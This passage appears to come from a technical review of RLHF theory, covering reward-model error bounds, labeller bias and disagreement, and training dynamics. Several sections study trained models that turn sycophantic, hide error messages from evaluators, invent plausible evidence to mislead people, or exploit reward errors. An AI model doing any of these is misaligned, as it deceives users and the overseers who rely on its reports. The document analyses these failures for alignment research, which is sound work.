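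A KL penalty also provides some coverage automatically. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, tilting can raise a probability by at most a factor of exp(λ). Ji and colleagues list an earlier result for preference data in which a method without pessimism achieves the 1/m rate, but with this factor in its bound. The factor is 7.4 at λ = 2, which may be acceptable, but about 22,000 at λ = 10.

The error also depends on how developers spread their labels across prompts. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study numerical ratings of several responses to each prompt, ignoring any error that is the same for all responses to a prompt. When the reward model comes from a finite set of candidates, their error bounds have one term that shrinks only with the number of prompts and another that shrinks with the total number of ratings, so rating more responses to the same prompts reduces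 only the second term. They also find that fitting differences between ratings, rather than the ratings themselves, removes the bias from prompt-level effects the model cannot represent. In linear models, however, fitting differences can increase the random error, so neither method is always better.

### Bounds for the whole training process

Two analyses from early 2026 address how far the objective measured during training can be from the one developers care about. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, derive an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of prompts. They assume that the true reward is a linear function of known features and that training uses this reward, so their result covers the error from having too few prompts but not the error of a learned reward.

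Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse both the learned reward and clipping in the KL penalty. Developers estimate the penalty from log(π/π₀) on sampled responses, and often clip each value to between −τ and τ because a few extreme values can make the estimate unstable. They bound the gap between the clipped, sampled objective with the learned reward and the exact objective with the true reward. For a policy fixed in advance, the gap is at most the sum of three terms. In the table, P is the number of prompts, J the number of responses sampled for each, β the penalty weight, and δ the allowed chance that the bound fails.

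| Error | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | (1 + 2βτ) × [√(log(4/δ)/2P) + √(log(4/δ)/2PJ)] | 0.044 |
| Reward shift | √(C ε²) | 0.50 |
| KL clipping | β × average amount removed by clipping | 0.005 |

The example assumes 10,000 prompts with four responses each, β = 0.05, τ = 10, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and C = 25. It also assumes that 1% of responses have a log ratio of 20, which clipping cuts to 10.

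More prompts and responses reduce only the sampling error. The change-of-distribution inequality again bounds the reward shift, but C now also reflects any difference between the prompts used for labelling and those used in deployment. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of a coverage for prompts and a worst-case coverage for responses. If these are 2 and 10, C is at most 20. The clipping error comes from changing the objective, so more data does not remove it.

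Choosing a policy after looking at the data increases the sampling error. In the example, picking the best of 20 saved versions of the model raises it from 0.044 to about 0.060. The theory also suggests a clipping threshold that balances noise against bias, which would clip about 4.4% of the log ratios in the example. But the choice of threshold affects only the two smaller terms.

A developer can calculate the sampling error before training and estimate the clipping error from sampled responses. The reward shift is harder to estimate because ε depends on the true rewards. Tang and colleagues note that developers usually cannot observe these rewards from comparisons, and they do not derive a rule for how many preference labels to collect.

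Even when ε is known, the bound soon becomes too large to be useful. Because log C is never smaller than the KL divergence, a policy 10 nats from the base has a coverage of at least 22,000. Keeping the reward-shift bound below 0.1 would then require ε to be under 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Best-of-64 has a coverage of only about 32, but still needs ε below 0.018. Regret bounds have a similar problem. Liu reports that at the sample sizes in the paper's simulations, its guarantees for the pessimistic method are weaker than what returning the base policy would give.

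## What happens when the human feedback itself is biased or incomplete?

Collecting more comparisons makes a reward model better at predicting labellers' choices, but this helps only if those choices reflect what the designers want. Labellers may favour answers that agree with them, overlook something important, see only part of what a model did, or disagree with one another. A reward model that predicted such labellers perfectly would still differ from the true reward, so the error ε in the regret bounds would level off above zero.

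### Labellers who prefer agreement

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief instead of correcting it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* traces it from the labels to the trained policy. Suppose a user states a false belief in a prompt, and labellers choose a response that agrees over one that corrects it 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing response's reward is then higher by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. More comparisons would measure this gap more precisely but would not close it.

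If the responses differ only in whether they agree, tilting multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 for each unit of λ. If the base policy agrees half the time, the trained policy would agree 60% of the time at λ = 1 and 88% at λ = 5. The trained policy can therefore favour agreement much more strongly than the labellers did.

In general, responses within each group have different scores. Let p be the probability that the base policy agrees, and let M₁ and M₀ be the averages of exp(λr̂) over its agreeing and correcting responses. Applying the covariance condition for tilted policies to a yes-or-no property gives

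change in the share of agreeing responses = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀)/Z.

Optimisation makes agreement more common exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. For small λ, the change is about λp(1 − p) times the gap between the two groups' average rewards. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base policy is evenly split. If the base policy agrees 1% of the time, optimisation would raise that rate to only 1.5% at λ = 1 in the example above. A model that is sure of its facts therefore has some protection, although the rate would still reach 7% at λ = 5.

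The gap in average reward can wrongly predict which behaviour stronger optimisation will favour. Suppose the base policy agrees 40% of the time and every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing responses, 90% score 0 and the 10% that are especially charming score 3. Corrections have the higher average, 1 against 0.3, but strong enough optimisation favours the agreeing responses that score 3.

| λ | M₁ (agreeing) | M₀ (correcting) | Share agreeing | Penalty needed |
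|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 35% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.91 | 2.72 | 42% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 41.2 | 7.39 | 79% | 0.86 |

Light optimisation reduces sycophancy, but heavier optimisation nearly doubles it, so a developer who tested only a lightly trained policy would wrongly conclude that optimisation reduces sycophancy. The paper's example swaps the two groups, so agreement first rises and then falls.

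### From labels to the reward gap

When the Bradley-Terry formula describes the labellers exactly, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that labellers choose an agreeing response over a correcting one. Near-certain choices weigh heavily in this average, so the gap can be negative even when labellers favour agreement in most comparisons. Suppose 10% of agreeing responses are absurd and labellers choose them over a correction only 2% of the time, but choose the other 90% of agreeing responses 60% of the time. Labellers then favour agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average reward for agreeing is 0.02 lower than for correcting. In practice, this negative gap would do little to prevent agreement, because tilting quickly removes the absurd responses. By λ = 0.1, the policy already agrees more often than the base policy.

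Real choices may not fit the formula. If all the choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted model is off by 2 percentage points on average, then under the paper's bound the reward gap could be up to 0.22 smaller than the labellers' bias, so a bias of 0.41 would still produce a positive reward gap.

The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a doubtful suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to agree with the user and 64 with an instruction to correct the user, then scored them with three open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the larger reward models did no better.

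When best-of-n was then applied to a separate model, sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The same model also became more sycophantic after PPO training. The measured gaps may partly reflect style, because the instruction to agree could also have made responses warmer or more confident, and the experiment did not control for length or sentiment.

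The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses when the user's belief is false. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above its base level is

log(M₁/M₀)/λ,

or zero if this is negative. The last column of the table gives its values. Among all policies that do not increase sycophancy, the corrected one is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary tilted policy. It leaves the base policy's own sycophancy in place, however, and it needs a detector that can recognise agreement with a false belief. Training could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes as well. The paper does not test the correction, although it cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

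The result depends mainly on the bias being systematic. If labellers' mistakes favoured agreement and correction equally often and equally strongly, they would create no average gap. The paper conjectures that the bias is worse when people label responses to their own prompts, since they may share the misconception. If so, having someone else label the responses would help more than collecting more labels from the same people.

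### Rewards that leave something out

A proxy can also do harm by ignoring something valuable, even if it measures everything else perfectly. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world as a list of attributes, such as an answer's accuracy and level of detail. More of any attribute is better, but they all share limited resources, so once those are used up, one attribute can increase only if another decreases. The proxy rewards some attributes and omits at least one.

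If optimisation converges, every attribute the proxy reward omits ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the optimiser could lower it further and use the freed resources for something the proxy rewards. This need not be a disaster, because the lowest level may be tolerable.

Suppose a measures detail and b measures accuracy, with the shared limit a + b ≤ 0. The true reward is −e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ, so each attribute matters more the scarcer it is, but the proxy rewards only a.

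| Detail a | Accuracy b | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |

Starting from the values in the first row, optimisation raises the true reward until the two attributes are equal, then lowers it. If accuracy could not fall below −0.5, training would end with a true reward of about −2.3, still higher than at the start. If there is no floor, the true reward can fall without limit.

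Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens generally under two conditions. The first is that the feasible states that reach any given level of true reward form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or bad. This holds when attributes bring diminishing returns for the resources they use. The condition fails if the true reward in the example is a + b, since trading one attribute for the other then leaves the true reward unchanged. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. The true reward then ends below any chosen level under any optimisation method that runs until the proxy reaches its maximum.

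Their illustration is a system that recommends online content. The designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. If the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, the true reward is their sum, 16. Optimising only the first two lowers it to about 14.1, with diversity and well-being at zero. The loss stops there because, under this limit, pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees them, so the illustration shows overoptimisation but not the unlimited harm the theorem describes.

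The paper proves several remedies, assuming in addition that the true reward and the resource limit are smooth and have suitably curved shapes.

- If the optimiser keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, any gain in a correctly specified proxy is a gain in true reward.
- If people can update the proxy often, they can reward the attributes that currently bring the most value per unit of resource. Small changes then improve the true reward, provided the optimiser lowers omitted attributes only to raise rewarded ones. Without that assumption, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.
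- If people do both, each time rewarding only the most and the least valuable attributes at the margin and holding the rest fixed, the process reaches the best possible state.

In the example, a unit of detail is initially worth about seven times as much as a unit of accuracy, so rewarding detail is right at first. A person who checked regularly would stop rewarding it once a unit of each was worth the same.

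These remedies require people to know the marginal value of every attribute, including those left out of the proxy. The KL penalty used in RLHF is a weaker substitute for holding attributes fixed, since it limits changes in probability whether or not they affect anything valuable. The theorem also assumes that the proxy ignores the omitted attribute completely, but a reward model that reads whole responses probably picks up some signal about most of their qualities. The clearest omissions are things that happen outside the text it reads. For instance, *RLHS* (2025) studies feedback that people give when they can only guess the consequences of following a model's advice.

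### Evaluators who see only part of the work

A software assistant may run hundreds of commands while the evaluator sees only a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) assumes that the evaluator forms a belief about what happened from the visible evidence, then compares two attempts by their expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns each attempt's apparent value instead of its true value.

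Suppose installing a program succeeds half the time. Success is worth 4, a failure with a visible error message is worth −2, and a failure whose error message the assistant has hidden is worth −4, because the user does not know to fix it. Doing nothing is worth 0. Installing normally is worth 1 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0 on average.

After a hidden failure, the log is empty. If the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure, and otherwise assumes that the assistant did nothing, an empty log looks worth −0.4. Hiding errors then appears to be worth ½ × 4 + ½ × (−0.4) = 1.8, more than the 1 for installing normally. Training favours hiding errors unless the evaluator thinks there is at least a 50% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure.

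Suppose instead that, by default, the log shows nothing when the assistant succeeds, that failures always show an error, and that the assistant can choose a long, detailed log that lowers the value of success from 4 to 3. When the log shows nothing, the evaluator must decide whether the assistant succeeded or never attempted the task.

| Action | True value | Apparent value if evaluator gives success 10% | Apparent value if evaluator gives success 90% |
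|---|---|---|---|
| Install, default log | 1 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Install, detailed log | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

The default installation is the best action, but it never looks best to the evaluator, whatever the evaluator believes. The assistant instead learns to produce needless detail if the evaluator is sceptical, and to do nothing if the evaluator is trusting.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the one that has the highest true value. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if evaluators overestimate it more, on average, and its apparent value is higher. It shows *overjustification* if evaluators underestimate it less but its true value is lower. Hiding errors is an example of deceptive inflation, and the detailed log is an example of overjustification. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

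If the best-looking policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the best-looking policy must have a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate than the truly best one. This follows because average apparent value equals true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, and the best-looking policy has a higher apparent value but a lower true value. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, state that the policy's net gain from misjudgement must at least equal its loss in true value. In one example, hiding errors gains 1.8 from misjudgement and loses 1 in true value.

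The most important assumption is that the evaluator's belief does not depend on the policy. An ideal evaluator who knew exactly how the assistant behaved would correctly discount a log that shows no errors, so apparent and true value would be the same on average. Real evaluators cannot do this for a policy that changes throughout training.

If the developer knows what evaluators believe, the reward model can account for those beliefs. Some ambiguity may remain, because two reward functions are indistinguishable when they have the same expected value under the evaluator's belief for everything the evaluator might see. In the first installation example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so no number of comparisons can show that people value the two differently. Lang and colleagues tested this approach with a simulated evaluator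 in four versions of their two examples. Standard training failed in all four. Training that used the evaluator's true beliefs found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. They also show that small mistakes about the beliefs have little effect when no ambiguity remains.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler step when the evaluator understands everything they can see. Developers would train the reward model only on what the evaluator saw, then apply it to the full record. If the model generalises well enough, it might score hidden events as a person would have. Li, Liu and colleagues instead reward a second model for exposing deception in the full record, and a verifier checks its claims. On a role-playing test, their method reduced deception by 26% more than the strongest alternative.

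### Do trained models become more convincing when wrong?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human evaluators to test how far a model's output can seem correct without being correct. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to judge it. In the second, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

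Correctness barely changed after training, but approval rose. The table gives rates before and after RLHF. The last column uses only problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
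| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models invented more plausible evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests. People evaluating programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's output but still made more mistakes. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models were correct more often and misled people far less often.

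Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a serious weakness in the question-answering results. The code showed that the reward models never received the story, so they could not identify correct answers. The policy received only the story's opening, which was too short to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases, so it could not learn to answer correctly.

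Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving the full story to both the reward model and the policy. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept these other changes but again hid the story from the reward model and cut the policy's copy short, accuracy stayed near chance. Accuracy had fallen when they reran the original set-up, so the other changes had some effect too. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

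The question-answering experiment is therefore poor evidence about well-run RLHF, but it fits the theory of limited observation, since a reward model without access to the story can only reward how an argument looks. The repeat experiment suggests that giving the reward model and the policy the relevant information can remove much of the incentive to mislead.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also finds that approval can rise while honesty falls. After RLHF, the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose to over 80%. On a benchmark of marketplace conversations, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) became more frequent. The increases were smaller on a benchmark of political questions, between about 4% and 10%. Evaluators may not be able to check a response when they rate it, so the result could come from limited observation,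 a preference for pleasing answers, or both.

### Labellers who disagree

The analyses of sycophancy and limited observation treat the labellers as one person. In practice, developers pool choices from many people, who sometimes follow different instructions, and train the reward model without information about who made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can represent any set of scores.

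*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. A colour gets one point each time a person ranks it above another colour, so red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people prefer blue to everything else.

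Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these choices gives rewards of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. These rewards imply that people choose red over blue 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. Without the comparisons involving green, blue would have had the higher reward. Adding a response that nobody likes best can therefore change which of the others training favours.

As the KL penalty weakens, training moves all the probability to the Borda winner. Whether this is a mistake depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose three people prefer blue to red and two prefer red to blue. Red would be the better choice if the three like red nearly as much as blue and the other two cannot stand blue. Pairwise choices do not record how strong these preferences are, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such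 choices, however many are collected.

They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find information about grants for poorer students slightly annoying, valuing it at −1, while the other 20% value it at 20. The average value is 3.2, but four out of five users prefer answers without the information, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher. The Borda ranking matches average value if individual differences act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. That assumption fails here because users differ far more in how they value answers with the grant information than answers without it.

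Noise in each person's choices can also help, because people choose more consistently when they care more. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds the ratio between the best possible average value and that of the Borda winner. If values lie between 0 and 1 and each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula with values multiplied by s, the ratio is at most

[(s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ)]².

This is 1.2 for s = 1 and 25 for s = 10. As s grows, even a slight preference makes the choice almost certain, and the guarantee disappears.

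Borda count also gives labellers a reason to lie. If the three people who prefer blue falsely ranked red last, blue would win with 6 points, against 5 for green and 4 for red. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person chosen at random.

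Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range indicates disagreement among people or between the instructions they followed. They tried the model on a public dataset in which half the comparisons are based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without labeling which was which. They tested whether the model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards.

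| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each response by the low end of its predicted range, which penalises answers that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. Predicting a range did not help by itself. The experiment tested only how reward models rank responses and did not train a policy. Judging by the low end would also penalise the grant information, which most users rate poorly.

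All of these results assume that each labeller has a definite preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption because people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked. In two datasets, they found that labellers' inconsistencies were systematic and didn't cancel out. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent labellers reversed the majority's judgement of whether a response was harmful.

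## Is a more accurate reward model always better to train on?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs it orders correctly. For best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate reward model is the best possible one. But training changes the policy in small steps and usually stops before it reaches the tilted policy. How far it gets depends on the sizes of the scores and on which responses the policy already produces.

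### How gradient training moves probability

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO change a model's parameters in the direction that raises the average proxy reward fastest. In the simplest model of this process, each response y to a single prompt has its own parameter θ(y), and its probability is exp(θ(y)) divided by the sum of these terms over all responses (a softmax). The parameter then grows at the rate

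π(y) × (r̂(y) − r̄),

where r̄ is the average proxy reward under the current policy. The difference r̂(y) − r̄ is the response's advantage. A response needs both a high advantage and a substantial probability to grow quickly.

Tilting differs because raising λ changes the odds between two responses by the same factor however rare they are. In the crashing-program example, the good response A starts with an advantage of 0.68 and the exploit C with 1.68. Gradient training multiplies these advantages by the responses' probabilities, 0.30 and 0.01, which gives growth rates of 0.204 and 0.017. It therefore lowers the odds of C against A at first, while tilting always raises them. Without the KL penalty, and with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the step size, A has 90% of the probability by time 10 and C has less than 1%.

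### Rewards that hardly vary

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the reward variance, which is the variance of the proxy reward across the policy's own responses to a prompt. In the simple model, the average proxy reward rises at the rate

sum over y of π(y)² × (r̂(y) − r̄)²,

which is never more than the reward variance, because π(y)² is at most π(y). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the true reward changes at a rate of at most √(Var(r̂) × Var(r*)). If the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score, neither reward can change quickly.

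This limit applies to the current policy, but Razin and colleagues prove that the variance cannot grow fast enough during training to remove the problem. For any policy that chooses tokens through a softmax, the time needed to raise the average of any reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The constant depends on the length of the responses and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters.

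A reward model can rank every response correctly and still have arbitrarily low variance, for example if all its scores are within a thousandth of one another. A model that puts almost all pairs in the wrong order can have higher variance if it gives one good response a very high score. Razin and colleagues prove that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and a very inaccurate one that raises it in a time of order 1/p, where p is the initial probability of the highly scored response. With 1,000 possible responses, the faster reward model can have an accuracy of 0.2% or less.

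Multiplying all the scores by a large number would fix the slow training caused by low variance if training used exact gradients. But real training estimates the gradient from sampled responses. When the variance is low, noise can dominate that estimate, and larger scores amplify the noise too. Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them, and found in preliminary tests that rescaling did not change the trends. GRPO, a popular method, divides rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt. According to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), this acts as an adaptive step size, so it may offset some of the slowdown.

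The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose two responses are equally good, but one reward model gives a high score to only the first and another gives a high score to only the second. A policy that almost never produces the first response gets nearly constant scores from the first reward model, so it learns faster from the second.

Razin and colleagues tested these predictions on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, using the existing reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five proxies on preference data, varying the share of prompts with policy-written responses from 0% to 100%. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between true rewards without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained proxies.

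| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 50% policy responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 0% policy responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

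The sixth proxy raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These results come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to have low variance, so they show that accuracy can be a misleading guide to which reward model is better to train on, but not how often it is.

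The early lead did not last in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less KL divergence from the base policy.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies of about 1 to 3 billion parameters with four public reward models of up to 8 billion. The reward model that produced the highest true reward differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy in the main comparison, and its scores rose the most during training, but it was too inaccurate for this to produce the largest gain in true reward.

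### Errors that help and errors that stall training

Low reward variance slows training even when the reward model ranks outputs perfectly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the effects of errors in individual scores and distinguishes five cases.

| Error in the proxy | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A response that is not the best gets a wrong score below the policy's starting average | Benign, because the response loses probability anyway |
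| A very unlikely response gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited time |
| A likely, mediocre response gets a low score | Beneficial, because training does not get stuck on it |
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because it can cause reward hacking |
| A bad but likely response gets a middling score | Harmful, because training can get stuck on it |

The benign effect of low scores follows from the growth formula. With exact gradients, the average proxy reward never falls, so a response that starts below the average stays below it. In a real network, however, responses share parameters, so a step that favours one response also favours similar ones, and a low-scoring response can gain probability if it resembles a high-scoring one.

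Shang and colleagues use an example with five responses to show how a mediocre one can stall training. The best response has a true reward of 1, the mediocre one has 0.8 and the other three have −1. In one version, the policy initially gives the mediocre response 50% of the time and the best one 5%, so the average reward is 0. The best response has the larger advantage, but its parameter grows at a rate of only 0.05, compared with 0.40 for the mediocre one. The best response therefore becomes rarer, even though training uses the true reward.

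Once the bad responses have almost disappeared, the mediocre response is so common that its reward is close to the average, and it hardly loses probability. The probability p of the best response then grows at a rate of about 2 × 0.2 × p², where 0.2 is the gap between the two responses' rewards, so recovery takes a time of about 1/(0.4p). Solving the equations numerically gives the following comparison with a proxy that scores the mediocre response −1.

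| | Mediocre response scored 0.8 | Mediocre response scored −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial growth rate, best response | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Initial growth rate, mediocre response | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Initial reward variance | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Lowest probability of the best response | about 0.02% | 5% |
| Time until the best response reaches 50% | tens of thousands | about 9 |

Until about time 12, the policy trained on the true reward has the higher average true reward. After that, the policy trained on the wrong score has the higher average, and in the long run the difference is very large.

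The example also shows that initial reward variance can fail to predict how well training goes. The true reward starts with the higher variance, but training on it stalls because the variance collapses as the policy settles on the mediocre response.

The same equations explain the harm from middling scores. If the likely response had a true reward of −1 and the proxy gave it 0.8, the policy would spend all that time producing a bad response, even though the proxy ranks the best response first.

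### What the stalling theorem proves

Shang and colleagues prove that stalling can last arbitrarily long. Let p now be the initial probability of the best response. Training on the true reward takes time of at least order p^(−14/13) to come within a chosen margin of the best reward, while training on the altered proxy takes time of at most order 1/p. The difference between the two times grows without limit as p shrinks.

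The exponents are so close that the theorem guarantees little for ordinary values of p. For the rewards in the example, its conditions require p to be below about one in a million. With a margin of 0.1, p must be below about 10⁻⁷⁸ for the printed bounds to prove that training on the true reward is slower. Training in the example stalls at p = 5%, so the effect also occurs at much larger values of p than the theorem covers.

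The proof assumes one prompt, a separate parameter for each response, exact gradients, very small steps and no KL penalty. The example behaved the same way when Shang and colleagues estimated the gradient from sampled responses. Assuming separate parameters matters more. When the best and mediocre responses have similar features, learning the mediocre one also makes the best one more likely. If they are extremely similar, rewarding the mediocre one may be necessary. When their features point in opposite directions, the stall lasts longer and may never end.

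### Should partly correct answers earn partial credit?

Shang and colleagues tested this idea on instructions that a program can check. They added the same two requirements to every prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO. One reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only complete success could teach it both, but did so in only about half of the runs. In the others, the model learned neither because it produced too few fully correct responses to learn from. When the model initially met the two requirements about equally often, both rewards tended to work. Two other models, from the Llama and OLMo families, gave similar results.

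The starting probabilities alone do not determine whether partial credit helps. For some pairs of requirements with very different starting probabilities, partial credit taught both quickly while the all-or-nothing reward failed. This fits the analysis of similar features, since practising one requirement may help with another. Shang and colleagues also cite work in which training began with partial credit and later rewarded only full success. When the model almost never succeeded at the start, this did better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

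### Errors among the highest scores

If errors on unlikely responses are benign, it may seem strange that a rare exploit can ruin a policy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, conclude that errors among the best responses matter most, although the base policy rarely produces such responses. They analyse the tilted policy, assuming that the true rewards of base responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the proxy has the same spread but may put responses in the wrong order. If m(u) is the true reward of a response with proxy score u, the average true reward is

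∫ m(u) exp(λu) du / ∫ exp(λu) du.

For a given λ, the KL divergence is the same however the proxy orders the responses, so the formula compares reward models at equal distance from the base policy. At λ = 10, or 1.3 nats, a perfect proxy gives an average of 0.90. Reversing the order of the worst 10% of responses lowers this by about a millionth, while reversing the best 10% lowers it by 0.01. If the proxy ranks the best 10% correctly and reverses all the rest, the average is 0.64 at λ = 10 and 0.93 at λ = 30, where a perfect proxy gives 0.97.

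Confusing excellent responses with very good ones does limited damage, since reversing the ranking of the top 10% cannot bring the average below 0.9 under strong optimisation. Giving top scores to bad responses does far more damage. Swapping the scores of the best 1% and the worst 1% lowers the average to about 0.81 at λ = 10 and 0.36 at λ = 100.

The two analyses agree once we take training time into account. Suppose the proxy is wrong only on a set of responses, by at most Δ. Shang and colleagues prove that, up to time T, training on the proxy and training on the true reward give policies that differ by at most δ in the probability of any set of responses, provided the misjudged responses start with a total probability of at most

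(2δ/Δ) × exp(−10B²T),

where B is the length of the longest feature vector. With B = 1, Δ = 2 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁷ at T = 1 and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at T = 2. The longer the training, the rarer a misjudged response must be for the guarantee to hold.

In the crashing-program example, gradient training without a penalty at first raises the average true reward above 0.98, while the best tilted policy reaches only 0.51. But the exploit keeps a positive advantage, and the trained policy shifts to it at around time 300. Best-of-n has no such delay because it returns a rare exploit as soon as one appears among the draws.

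Zhang and colleagues tested their conclusion with rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, and a smaller model checked which criteria each response met. GPT-4.1 then refined the criteria by comparing pairs of responses from stronger models. The table compares criteria refined using one pair from a good model with criteria refined using one pair from a better model. Accuracy is agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences, with ties counted as errors. GPT-4.1 also judged the final policies, and the win rate is against a stronger version of the policy, Qwen3-8B.

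| Criteria | Accuracy, high-quality pairs | Accuracy, low-quality pairs | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
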